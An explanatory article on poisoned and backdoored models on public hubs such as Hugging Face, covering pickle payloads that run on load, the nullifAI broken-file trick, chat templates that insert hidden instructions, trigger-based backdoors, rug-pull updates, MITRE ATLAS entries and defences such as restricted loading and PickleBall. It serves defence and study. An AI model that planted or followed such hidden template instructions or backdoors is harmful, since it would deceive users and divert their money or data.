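# Poisoned and backdoored AI models on public model marketplaces

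## What a published model contains and when its parts run

A model hub, also called a marketplace, is a public website where anyone can publish or download AI models, most of them free. The main one is Hugging Face, which *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of its download records, describes as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. Developers of open-weight models release the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Publishing on Hugging Face takes little more than an account, so an attacker can upload a model that harms whoever uses it. A company that builds on that model may carry the harm into its own product.

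Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026. A repository is one published model with all its files and their history. Nvidia, the chipmaker, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, and promised that it would stay open to every model builder. In late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). As of December 4, Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 if regulators agree, according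 to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

Companies build on these models because using an open model costs less than training their own or renting one whose owner keeps the weights private. They can also run an open model on their own machines and adapt it to their own data. In a report on open-source AI, Hugging Face (2026) found that over 30% of the Fortune 500 had verified accounts on its site. Much of the work companies do with these models is routine, such as using small models to support search, tagging and document processing.

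The model a company downloads often does not come from the laboratory that trained it. Independent developers accounted for 39% of downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, and Hugging Face notes that individuals and small groups focus on shrinking, adapting and republishing other people's models. One community account, Unsloth, publishes copies that need less memory or are ready for further training. It ranks third among the sources from which other models on the site derive, behind Alibaba's Qwen family and Google, according to figures from Hugging Face's summer report quoted by Constellation Research. A user who trusts Alibaba may therefore be running a copy republished by someone else, who could have changed the files.

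### Inside a repository

*Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a guide to how these folders work, lists the contents of a typical one. For a language model they look roughly like this:

| File | What it holds | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| README.md | A description for human readers | Never, except on the reader |
| config.json | The model's design: number of layers, size of the vocabulary and so on | On loading |
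| Several numbered .safetensors files, with an index | The weights, split into pieces | The runtime reads them on loading and computes every answer from them |
| tokenizer.json | The vocabulary for turning text into numbers | With every prompt and reply |
| tokenizer_config.json, special_tokens_map.json | Special markers, maximum input length, often the chat template | With every prompt |
| generation_config.json | How to pick the next word, and when to stop | With every reply |
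| Python files (optional) | Code that the model's design needs | Usually on loading |

The runtime in the table is the software that loads a model and runs it. The weights are by far the largest part of a published model. In an example from Hugging Face's documentation, they total about 16 gigabytes, split into four pieces. A careful person could read most of the other files in an afternoon, but the weights are billions of numbers, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what the model will do.

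The chat template, which few users know about, is a small program that marks which parts of a conversation are the user's words, the model's earlier replies and any standing instructions. The model needs these markers because it reads the conversation as one continuous text. The template is written in a templating language called Jinja2, and the runtime passes the whole conversation through it before every reply, as Düzgün explains. The user sees the chat window but not the template's output, so if the template adds a sentence of its own, the model reads it without the user seeing it.

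The optional Python files exist because configuration and weights alone do not make a working model. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* points out that the names attached to the blocks of weights are only conventions until code interprets them. The runtime already has that code for familiar designs, but the uploader may supply it for a new one. Banning code from repositories would therefore shut out some honest and inventive work. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs such files only if the user switches on a setting, which many tutorials tell people to do.

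A malicious configuration file can start code while a model loads, without any change to the weights, according to earlier research cited in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026).

### Pickle, Safetensors and GGUF

Weights come in several file formats, and the format decides a good deal about what an attacker can do with the file.

Pickle is Python's format for saving objects. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, has traditionally saved weights this way, usually in files ending in .bin, .pth or .ckpt. Opening a pickle file can run code, because the file consists of instructions for rebuilding the saved object and those instructions may call other programs. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* warned that a malicious file posing as a model can give an attacker full control of the user's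 computer. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* observes that code in a weights file is not always malicious, so a program that checks these files has to examine what the code does.

Safetensors is Hugging Face's replacement. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file in this format holds a header describing the weights, followed by the raw numbers, with no executable content. The loader rejects a file if the weights listed in the header do not fill it exactly, so nothing else can be added at the end. If a repository offers both formats, the Transformers library uses Safetensors. The "safe" in the name refers only to code execution. A Safetensors file can hold the weights of a model trained to lie, and it will load without an error. The format also does not protect against the template or the Python files in the same folder.

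GGUF is a file format for people who run language models on their own computers, with programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio. It packs the weights, the settings and the chat template into a single file. Most GGUF files are quantized, meaning they store the weights at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. The header records where each block of weights begins and ends, and Düzgün notes that runtimes read exactly those stretches and ignore any other bytes in the file. An attacker can therefore append data to a GGUF file without changing how the model behaves. Because everything is in one file, users who think they are installing only the weights also install the publisher's chat template.

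### From upload to product

An uploader creates a repository under their own account name with a single command, adds files to it, and can change those files later. None of these steps runs anything on another person's machine.

A developer writes one line of code containing the model's name, and the library downloads and loads the files. Unless the developer specifies an exact version, the library takes the latest one, which may not be the version a colleague tested. The uploader's code can first run during loading. Code inside the weights can run if they are in pickle format, and the repository's Python files can run if the developer has allowed it. This code has the developer's permissions, which on a work computer often include access to saved passwords and keys to the company's cloud accounts. It can run before the model answers any questions, so testing the model's answers comes too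 late to prevent it.

The runtime executes the chat template at every turn of a conversation. The model then computes its reply from the uploader's weights and tends to follow any instructions the template has added. An attacker can exploit both steps without any code that a security team would recognize as malware.

Many companies then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of their own data. They have to load it first, so any code that runs on loading runs on the training machine, where the company's data is. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally not the template or tokenizer, which the company saves with its new model. Quantization often follows. The converter rounds every weight and, if the target is GGUF, usually copies the template into the new file. Changing the weights in either step might remove a hidden behavior, but an attacker can also build a model that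 misbehaves only after the change.

Finally, the company puts the model into a product. If the company has connected the model to email, a database or a command line, other software acts on the model's output, so an instruction in the uploader's file can cause an action on the company's systems.

Nguyen and colleagues searched elsewhere for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of at least one open-source project. The flagged models also appeared in 185 software packages and more than 1,200 live applications, and 419 fine-tuned models were descended from them. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, had over 655,000 downloads. The database had flagged it because its pickle file could run code. It appeared in 449 projects, five of which shipped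 it inside container images, the bundles of software that companies install on production servers. The researchers found no sign in the coding patterns they extracted from these projects that anyone checked where a model came from or cleaned it before use.

These figures are not a count of attacks, because the database flags files for risky features as well as for proven malice, and a program that names a model may never have been run. The study does show that a stranger's upload can reach a production server, that many people use this route, and that they mostly rely on their tools' default settings.

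### Poisoned models and the attacker behind them

A poisoned model is one whose weights or other files somebody has deliberately altered to harm its users. The payload is what the attack does once it runs, such as stealing passwords. Some poisoned models run the payload at the first opportunity. Others contain a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger can be a phrase in the user's message, a date, or a change made to the model, such as quantization. Until the trigger occurs, a well-made backdoored model behaves like an unpoisoned one and does as well on tests.

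Malicious logic can be in executable code, such as a pickle file or a Python script, in the chat template that builds the prompt, or in the model's own computation, meaning the weights and the sequence of operations that the runtime performs with them. Its location affects how hard it is to find. Security software has been detecting the traces of malicious code for decades, and a template is short enough for a person to read, though people may not think to check it. Weights contain no readable line that a reviewer could identify as malicious.

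Where a threat sits in a model and when it activates are separate questions. Code in a weights file typically runs when the file is loaded, which happens early, and often on a developer's own computer. A backdoor in the template or the weights can stay inactive until the model is in a product with real customers and someone enters the trigger. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used sorts threats into deserialization (code that runs as the file opens), backdoors (changes to the model's structure that respond to particular inputs) and runtime threats (unsafe operations during use). These categories mix location with timing, and separating the two makes it easier to see which defense applies. For example, a sealed-off test machine will confine code that runs on loading, but a week of trouble-free answers on that machine is little evidence against a backdoor whose trigger phrase nobody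 typed.

The attacker throughout is someone who can only publish files. They can open an account, take any unused name, write a flattering description, put anything into any file, and revise it after people have begun to use it. They can also test the upload on their own computer, since the common runtimes are free to download. But they have no access to the victim's systems, cannot see the victim's prompts, and do not choose the victim's runtime or its settings. The files must therefore contain everything the attack needs or fetch it once they run.

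The attacker also needs somebody to download the model, which can be difficult even on an open site. By Hugging Face's count, about half of the models it hosts have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. A model uploaded under an unknown name will probably go unnoticed, so attackers have a strong reason to imitate a well-known developer, offer a convenient smaller copy of a popular model, or acquire a name that other people's software already requests.

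Poisoning someone else's training data is a different attack from uploading a poisoned model. The attacker plants text or images where an honest developer's training run will pick them up, and the developer unknowingly publishes the damaged model. The attacker has to guess how much of the planted material will get through and how it will affect the model. Someone who uploads a poisoned model can edit or retrain the finished model as often as necessary and publish it only when the result works. Some uploaders also use poisoned data to put a backdoor into the weights, but they use their own data and training run.

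## How MITRE ATLAS classifies the attack

Security teams describe attacks on AI systems using ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalog. It is published by MITRE, an American nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. MITRE based much of ATLAS on ATT&CK, its existing and widely used catalog of attacks on ordinary computer networks. When the ATLAS website opened in June 2021, 14 of its 16 main categories came from ATT&CK, according to a MITRE release note (2021). The entries draw on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *MITRE ATLAS*. A red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

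An attacker alters a model, publishes it, makes it look trustworthy and waits for someone to download it. ATLAS has an entry for each of these steps, so an analyst can record which ones took place and look up the defenses against each.

### Tactics, techniques and ratings

A tactic is a goal the attacker has during an attack, such as getting into a system (Initial Access) or avoiding detection (Defense Evasion). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. For example, AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) has a sub-technique for models (AML.T0010.003). The July 2026 release of the ATLAS data file lists 16 tactics (MITRE, 2026), and a technique can serve more than one.

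The file also holds 37 mitigations, up from 26 in September 2025. MITRE links each mitigation to particular techniques and usually adds a sentence on how it helps. Each case study breaks an attack into steps and assigns each step a technique and a tactic. Some case studies describe real incidents, while others describe research exercises, such as PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers edited to show the danger. An exercise may include steps that nobody carried out. For example, in a case study about a doctored settings file for AI coding assistants, the Initial Access step is that the researchers "could have uploaded" the file to sites where programmers share such settings.

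Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. There are three ratings:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a similar demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an actual incident.

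### The entries for a poisoned model

The central entry is AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003), which MITRE places under Initial Access and rates Realized. It describes a victim who downloads an open-source model, most commonly to fine-tune it on a smaller private dataset. MITRE notes that loading a model often means running code saved in the model file, and that an attacker can compromise the model with ordinary malware or with techniques specific to AI. The entry covers the moment when a bad model enters the victim's systems, so an analyst needs other entries to describe what is wrong with the model and why anyone trusted it.

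| Entry | What the attacker does | Tactic | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001) | Puts a poisoned model on a hub or another public site | Resource Development | Realized |
| Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) | Alters a model or the files that come with it | AI Attack Staging, Persistence | Realized |
| – Poison AI Model (.000) | Changes the weights, by editing or by training | Same | Demonstrated |
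| – Modify AI Model Architecture (.001) | Adds or removes layers or operations | Same | Demonstrated |
| – Embed Malware (.002) | Hides code in the model files | Same | Realized |
| – Modify Prompt Construction Logic (.003) | Changes the chat template or related settings | Same | Demonstrated |
| User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | Relies on the victim to load or run the model | Execution | Realized |
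| Masquerading (AML.T0074) | Makes the upload look legitimate | Defense Evasion | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | Publishes an honest version first and a malicious update later | Defense Evasion | Realized |
| AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111) | Builds up a credible record before the attack | Defense Evasion | Demonstrated |

An attack counts as "User Execution" under Unsafe AI Artifacts if the victim merely loads the model, starts the runtime or sends a request. MITRE adds that the attacker does not need a software vulnerability, because the runtime may support the abused feature by design. Chat templates are one such feature, so a company can install every security update for its runtime and still run a malicious template.

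The three entries under Defense Evasion concern trust. Masquerading includes taking over a publisher's abandoned name on Hugging Face, so software that still requests the old name receives the attacker's files. A rug pull works because people often examine a component most closely when they first consider using it, as MITRE observes. Reputation Inflation is hard to defend against because the downloads, projects and account history that make the attacker look trustworthy are real. A rule such as "use only models with many downloads" would not stop a patient attacker.

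### The revision of July 31, 2026

On July 31, 2026, MITRE added Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, with sub-techniques for datasets, models and the tools that AI agents use. The same day, it also added Modify Prompt Construction Logic and revised Manipulate AI Model, Unsafe AI Artifacts and Masquerading.

Many older reports cite a different identifier, AML.T0058, for publishing a poisoned model. MITRE's sister site to ATLAS, D3FEND, still lists it on the page *Publish Poisoned Models*, which describes placing a new or altered model in a public registry or code repository. In the July file, AML.T0058 is no longer a technique. AML.T0115.001 covers the same act and lists the parts an attacker might alter, including the weights, configuration, architecture and saved code. AML.T0019, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, is also gone, and AML.T0115.000 covers its subject. Security teams should update both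 old identifiers in their own records.

The new sub-technique Modify Prompt Construction Logic covers attacks that the other three sub-techniques of Manipulate AI Model can miss. Those three deal with weights, architecture and malware, and a malicious chat template need not involve any of them. The new entry applies to templates, the markers that separate speakers, built-in instructions, tokenizer settings and the format in which a model calls other software. MITRE mentions GGUF files in particular, and lists hidden instructions, redirected tool use and manipulated output among the possible results.

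### Comparing the ratings

MITRE labels Embed Malware "Realized" because it has evidence that real attackers have hidden code in model files, but it labels Poison AI Model "Demonstrated" because its evidence for altered weights comes from demonstrations. This is a reasonable argument for dealing first with code that runs when a model is loaded.

The rating is a much weaker argument for ignoring the weights. Code that steals passwords has to read files and contact a server, and security software can detect both. A model with altered weights only gives a wrong answer now and then, which its owner may mistake for ordinary error. Attacks that victims rarely notice will produce few documented incidents, however often they happen. The rating probably reflects how visible the attack is as well as how much attackers use it.

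The ratings are also not fully consistent. MITRE rates Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) Realized, although it also produces a model with harmful weights, and the definition of Poison AI Model includes training on poisoned data. A separate entry for taking over a computer with malware inside AI files (AML.T0112.001) is rated only Feasible, which is hard to reconcile with the Realized rating for Embed Malware. A one-level difference between two entries should therefore carry little weight in a decision.

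Ratings can go out of date as well, since one documented incident is enough to turn a Demonstrated technique into a Realized one.

### An invented attack, step by step

Suppose an attacker wants to divert company payments and hopes some firm will use a small local model to answer staff questions about invoices.

| What happens | ATLAS entry | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker downloads a popular open model | Acquire Public AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0002.001) | Resource Development |
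| They publish an unaltered GGUF copy under a name much like a well-known publisher's | Masquerading (AML.T0074) | Defense Evasion |
| For four months they help users and collect downloads | Reputation Inflation (AML.T0111) | Defense Evasion |
| They change the chat template so that it adds a hidden instruction when a conversation mentions bank details | Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
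| They upload the altered file as a routine update | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001) and Rug Pull (AML.T0109) | Resource Development, Defense Evasion |
| A company's software fetches the latest version | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Initial Access |
| An employee asks where to send a payment, and the runtime processes the template | Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) | Execution |
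| The model gives the attacker's account number, and the employee pays | External Harms: Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Impact |

The company cannot notice the attack until its software fetches the update. All earlier steps happen on the attacker's computer or on the hub, so only the hub could have stopped the attack sooner.

The attack also doesn't follow the order in which MITRE lists the tactics. Initial Access is third of the 16 and AI Attack Staging is thirteenth, but this attacker finishes preparing the model (AI Attack Staging) before any victim downloads it (Initial Access), so the tactics are better read as the attacker's goals than as a sequence of steps.

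Another analyst might label some steps differently. Impersonation (AML.T0073), which covers posing as a trusted person or organization, would fit the borrowed name about as well as Masquerading. If the attacker had instead hidden password-stealing code in a pickle file, Embed Malware would replace Modify Prompt Construction Logic, and the code would run as soon as the company loaded the model. Most of the other steps would stay the same.

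### The mitigations, and what the catalog leaves out

MITRE attaches six mitigations to AML.T0010.003. They vary a good deal in how much they help against a stranger's upload.

| Mitigation | MITRE's advice | Value against a poisoned upload |
|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (AML.M0005) | Limit who can reach stored models, to prevent tampering and copying | Protects a good model inside the company but does not repair one that arrived poisoned |
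| Predictive AI Ensembles (AML.M0006) | Use several different models, so that a flaw in one does less damage | May outvote one bad classifier, but cannot stop code that runs on loading |
| Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) | Check that the model does not respond to backdoor triggers | Works if the testers happen to produce the trigger |
| Code Signing (AML.M0013) | Accept only properly signed model files | Reveals later changes to a file, but an attacker can sign their own upload |
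| AI Model Distribution Methods (AML.M0017) | Consider keeping models in the cloud, since an attacker could repackage an app with a malicious model | Little, because it protects the company's own product after release |
| AI Red Team (AML.M0035) | Send a controlled untrusted or modified model through the usual approval and deployment process | Shows whether the company's checks would catch such a model |

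MITRE added the red-team exercise on July 21, 2026. It is the most directly useful of the six because it tests the route a poisoned model would take. In a post on its Secure AI project, MITRE (2026) also described work on playbooks for rehearsing attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios included prompt injection against organizations' chatbots, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text a model reads.

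Some obvious defenses are missing from the list because MITRE puts them under other entries. It lists scanning (AML.M0016) under Unsafe AI Artifacts and Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, where it advises hubs to scan models before listing them. Checking a file's fingerprint (AML.M0014) and keeping an inventory of every component used to build an AI system (AML.M0023) appear under Unsafe AI Artifacts and the broader entry for supply chain compromise. A defender who looks up only AML.T0010.003 will miss all three, so it helps to read the mitigations for every step of the attack.

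MITRE attaches no mitigation directly to Modify Prompt Construction Logic, Rug Pull or Reputation Inflation. In the invented attack, however, the company could have kept out the altered update by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of the model.

ATLAS also gives no estimate of how likely any of these attacks is. A Realized rating does not indicate how many incidents have occurred, and the mitigations come without figures for cost or success rate. MITRE's advice on red teams leaves the ranking of attacks by likelihood and severity to the people who run each system. To do that, a company has to know which downloaded models it uses, what data and software each can access, and roughly how often malicious models appear on the hubs it uses.

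## The 2024 and 2025 models whose weights files contained code

According to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), almost all malicious models on Hugging Face as of 2025 used the pickle format. Attackers add code to the weights file, a technique MITRE calls Embed Malware. This takes no skill in machine learning, because they can leave the weights themselves unchanged. The security companies JFrog, in 2024, and ReversingLabs, in 2025, found such models on the site, though much of what they found looked like testing.

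### How opening a pickle file runs code

A program holds a model in memory as an object, a bundle of numbers, text and settings that may contain other objects. Pickle saves the object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone opens the file, Python follows the instructions in order and keeps the unfinished parts on a stack, a pile where each instruction adds items to the top or takes them off. At the stop instruction, Python returns the top item as the finished object.

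Most of the instructions do routine work, such as adding a number or filling a list. The dangerous ones import a function by name and call it with values from the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a file that prints a message before it delivers its data. A simplified version that prints "hello" would have these steps:

| Step | Instruction in the file | What Python does |
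|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import the function named "print" | Puts the function on the stack |
| 2 | Add the word "hello" | Puts the word on top of it |
| 3 | Call the function with that word | Prints "hello" on the screen |
| 4 | Add the saved data | Puts the data on top of the stack |
| 5 | Stop | Returns the data to the user |

The user receives the data as expected, and the printed word is the only sign that anything else happened. A function that copied passwords would leave no sign.

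Legitimate files also need the call instruction. The author of a library can name a function that rebuilds a complicated object, for example by reading weights from disk, and pickle writes the function's name and inputs into the file. But Python does not check that the function has anything to do with models. According to Python's *pickle* documentation, the file contains the function's name but not its code, so the code must already be on the computer that opens the file. This hardly restricts an attacker, because every Python installation includes functions that run system commands or execute text as a program.

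Even a pickle's import instruction can run code. Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) points out that importing a module, a file of Python code, executes the code in it. Researchers have publicized the dangers of pickle since 2011, and Python's documentation warns, "Only unpickle data you trust." Python also has a tool that displays a pickle's instructions without executing them, so scanners can inspect a file safely.

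An ordinary PyTorch weights file is a ZIP archive. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* shows that the archive stores the raw numbers separately from the pickle, which describes how they fit together. Loading plain weights therefore requires very few functions, so a loader can refuse all the others.

### JFrog's hundred models

JFrog's researchers built a system that checks new Hugging Face uploads several times a day. In February 2024 the company reported about 100 models with harmful payloads, not counting false alarms. News coverage included Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users' machines* (2024).

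About 95% of the models were in PyTorch formats and the rest were made with TensorFlow Keras, another neural network library, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. Keras models can run code without pickle because the format allows a "Lambda layer", a step in the model that runs a function written by the model's author. About half of the 100 models could hijack objects on the user's device. Around 20% opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer contacts the attacker's server and accepts commands from it.

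One of the reverse shells was in a model named goober2, from a new account named baller423. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a payload with separate versions for Windows and other systems. The payload connected to an address on KREONET, a South Korean research network, which suggested researchers might be behind it. After the model disappeared from the site, JFrog found other uploads with the same payload, but connecting to different addresses. The description of one of them, baller13, included a warning not to download it.

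To learn what the operators wanted, JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake passwords and a data scientist's usual software, and let it connect to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

JFrog concluded that researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had uploaded most of the "malicious" payloads on the site to show that code would run. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac. JFrog's own team had also uploaded a test model. The company didn't say how many of the 100 models were tests, so the number of real attackers is unknown. The figure is better read as a count of models that ran something their users had not asked for.

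A reverse shell planted by a researcher is still dangerous, because it gives a stranger control of the computer whatever the stranger intends. Users reported another model from the account behind baller13 as dangerous, which JFrog took as a sign that the model had victims. Hugging Face blocked the model after several reports. It usually left models that its scans marked as unsafe available for download, with a warning.

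### nullifAI: a broken file that still ran its code

On February 6, 2025, ReversingLabs (2025) announced that it had found two more models with reverse shells, and named the technique "nullifAI". Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged either model as unsafe.

Both pickle files were broken. The attacker had put the payload at the start of the list of instructions, which became invalid soon afterwards. Python does not check the whole list before it begins, so it executed the payload before reaching the invalid part and stopping with an error. ReversingLabs confirmed this by creating harmless broken files with instructions to write a line of text to disk. Loading them produced an error, but Python still wrote the text.

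A developer who sees such an error will probably assume the download failed and try another model. If the file came from a stranger and the loader was unrestricted, it is safer to assume that code has run, check the computer, and replace any passwords or keys stored on it.

The two models themselves were probably not much of a threat. The attacker had compressed them in a format that PyTorch's standard loading function does not support, so a victim would have had to unpack them some other way. They also did not imitate any popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a trial of the method. One of the repositories was named ballr7, which resembles the names in JFrog's report, and the attacker used the same kind of payload. ReversingLabs did not link its find to JFrog's, and the resemblance could be the work of a copycat.

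ReversingLabs reported the models on January 20, 2025, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed Picklescan, the scanner involved, so that it identifies threats in broken pickle files. It chose to keep allowing the pickle format and make it as safe as possible. According to ReversingLabs, the alternatives Hugging Face saw were to ban the format or do nothing.

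### Safetensors, and how much pickle remains

The Safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids the problem because it holds no code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the default format for distributing models on the company's site. Using Safetensors is a buyer's simplest defense against the models that JFrog and ReversingLabs found, but it works only if the publisher offers a Safetensors version and the buyer's software loads it.

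Many publishers still offer models as pickle files. Kellas and colleagues examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found pickle files in about 44.9% of them. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle.

Downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025, according to figures cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). The 2.1 billion figure overstates the exposure, because about 1.7 billion of those downloads were from repositories that also had a Safetensors copy, which Hugging Face's Transformers library loads in preference to pickle. Repositories with only pickle models had over 400 million downloads a month.

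Newer repositories use pickle much less. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle in 929, or 9.3%. Their publishers included OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The 9.3% is not directly comparable with the earlier 44.9%, which covers popular repositories of every age. The most likely explanation is that most new publishers have switched to other formats while older pickle models remain online and in use.

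Pickle persists partly because PyTorch's save function still uses it by default. Hugging Face said in April 2026 that it was working with PyTorch's developers to let PyTorch save models directly as Safetensors. Pickle is also more flexible than Safetensors because it can save almost any Python object, including unusual model designs and training records. Converting an old model can cause compatibility problems, and publishers who convert often keep the pickle copy for older software.

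Repositories with Safetensors weights can also contain pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included a pickle file of training settings. Such a file does nothing until somebody opens it, perhaps to see how the model was trained. A company that wants to avoid pickle files has to check every file in the repository, not just the weights.

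### Restricted loading in PyTorch

PyTorch has a restricted loader for weights that exist only as pickle. It reads the same instructions as the ordinary loader, but it calls only functions on a short approved list, mainly those needed to rebuild plain weights, instead of importing anything the file specifies. A reverse shell fails because the functions it needs are not on the list. PyTorch introduced the loader in 2022 as an option named `weights_only` and made it the default in version 2.6, released on January 29, 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

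In *BC-Breaking Change*, Mikayla Gawarecki, the developer who announced the change, cited an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who had attacked large training runs by inserting malicious code into saved models. The intern was an insider, but a poisoned upload works the same way.

The restricted loader also rejects harmless models. Kellas and colleagues inspected 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, and found that the loader would reject at least one model in 219 of them (15.4%). Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

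Refusals to load a file encourage users to turn the protection off. According to PyTorch's error message, loading again with `weights_only` set to false "will likely succeed" but can let the file run code. The same message can appear for a harmless model with an unusual design and for a reverse shell, so the user has to decide whether to trust the publisher. Some libraries turn restricted loading off for their users. The text-processing library flair does this because its models need functions outside the approved list, so someone who loads a flair model in the recommended way loses the protection without changing any setting.

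A company can prevent this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1, which makes PyTorch's loading function use the restricted loader even where a library's code selects the unrestricted one. Some models will then stop loading, and the company can review those individually.

The restricted loader has had security flaws. In PyTorch versions before 2.6, a malicious file could still run code through it, according to OSV's *PyTorch* advisory. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes another flaw, which let a file corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10.0, according to a notice from the Linux distributor Debian. A company that relies on restricted loading therefore needs at least that version. PyTorch's documentation says only that the option "narrows the surface"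 for such attacks.

### PickleBall

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall for the models that PyTorch's restricted loader rejects. They reasoned that a library's source code shows which functions its models need, so PickleBall makes a separate list of approved functions for each library instead of using one list for every model.

PickleBall starts from the library code that defines the model and traces every kind of object the model can contain. It then lists what a file may import and, in a much shorter list, what it may call. For YOLOv11, a family of models that recognize objects in images, the lists have 1,816 and 61 entries. The user loads the model through PickleBall instead of Python's own pickle software. If the file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder. This lets a safe model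 load even when it contains a leftover item that the analysis did not expect.

The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. Existing scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two. They ran one task on each harmless model and checked that the result matched its output under ordinary loading.

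PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, and so did PyTorch's restricted loader. They differed in how many harmless models they loaded:

| Library | Harmless models tested | Loaded by PyTorch's restricted loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| The other 12 libraries | 157 | 157 | 155 |
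| All | 252 | 157 (62.3%) | 201 (79.8%) |

In this test, PickleBall's advantage came entirely from four libraries whose models PyTorch's loader always rejected. For one of them, flair, PickleBall loaded nearly all the models. PickleBall did poorly on YOLO models mostly because they refer to the same function by different names, some of which it does not recognize as approved. It adds little delay, taking at most 30 seconds to analyze a library and typically slowing loading by about 2%.

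The perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence than it looks, because scanners had already caught nearly all of those models. PickleBall's design is a better argument for it, because an attacker who thinks of a new dangerous function still cannot call it unless the library needs it too. An attacker could still, in principle, combine approved functions in a harmful way. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack, but they left the question open. They also had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyze them properly, so companies cannot yet simply switch it on.

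Some pickle models will not load under either restriction. For untrusted models, PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* recommends an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one. Isolation protects best if the environment holds no passwords or company data and has no internet access, since a reverse shell has to reach the attacker's server. It would also limit the damage from Python scripts shipped with the weights, which a restricted pickle loader does not check.

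## A fake OpenAI model and a credential stealer, both run by scripts beside the weights

In 2026, attackers used ordinary scripts to spread malware in at least three campaigns on Hugging Face. Neither Safetensors nor PyTorch's restricted loader protects against such scripts. In the first campaign, users had to run the script themselves, following the attacker's instructions. In the other two, the loading library ran the attacker's code because the user had turned on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

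### Why some models need their own code

The Transformers library has code only for well-known model designs. If a university group invents a new kind of layer, it has to add a Python file describing the layer to its repository. The security company Checkmarx points out that a new tokenizer may need its own file too.

The library finds these files through config.json, where an entry called `auto_map` lists which Python file describes which part of the model. Loading then goes roughly like this:

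1. The library downloads config.json and reads it.
2. If it needs the uploader's Python files, it checks whether the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. The default is false.
3. If the setting is on, the library downloads the files and imports them, which executes the code in them.
4. It builds an empty model from the description in those files.
5. It reads the weights and fills the model with them.

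An attacker's code runs at step 3, before the library reads any weights, so the repository doesn't need to contain a working model.

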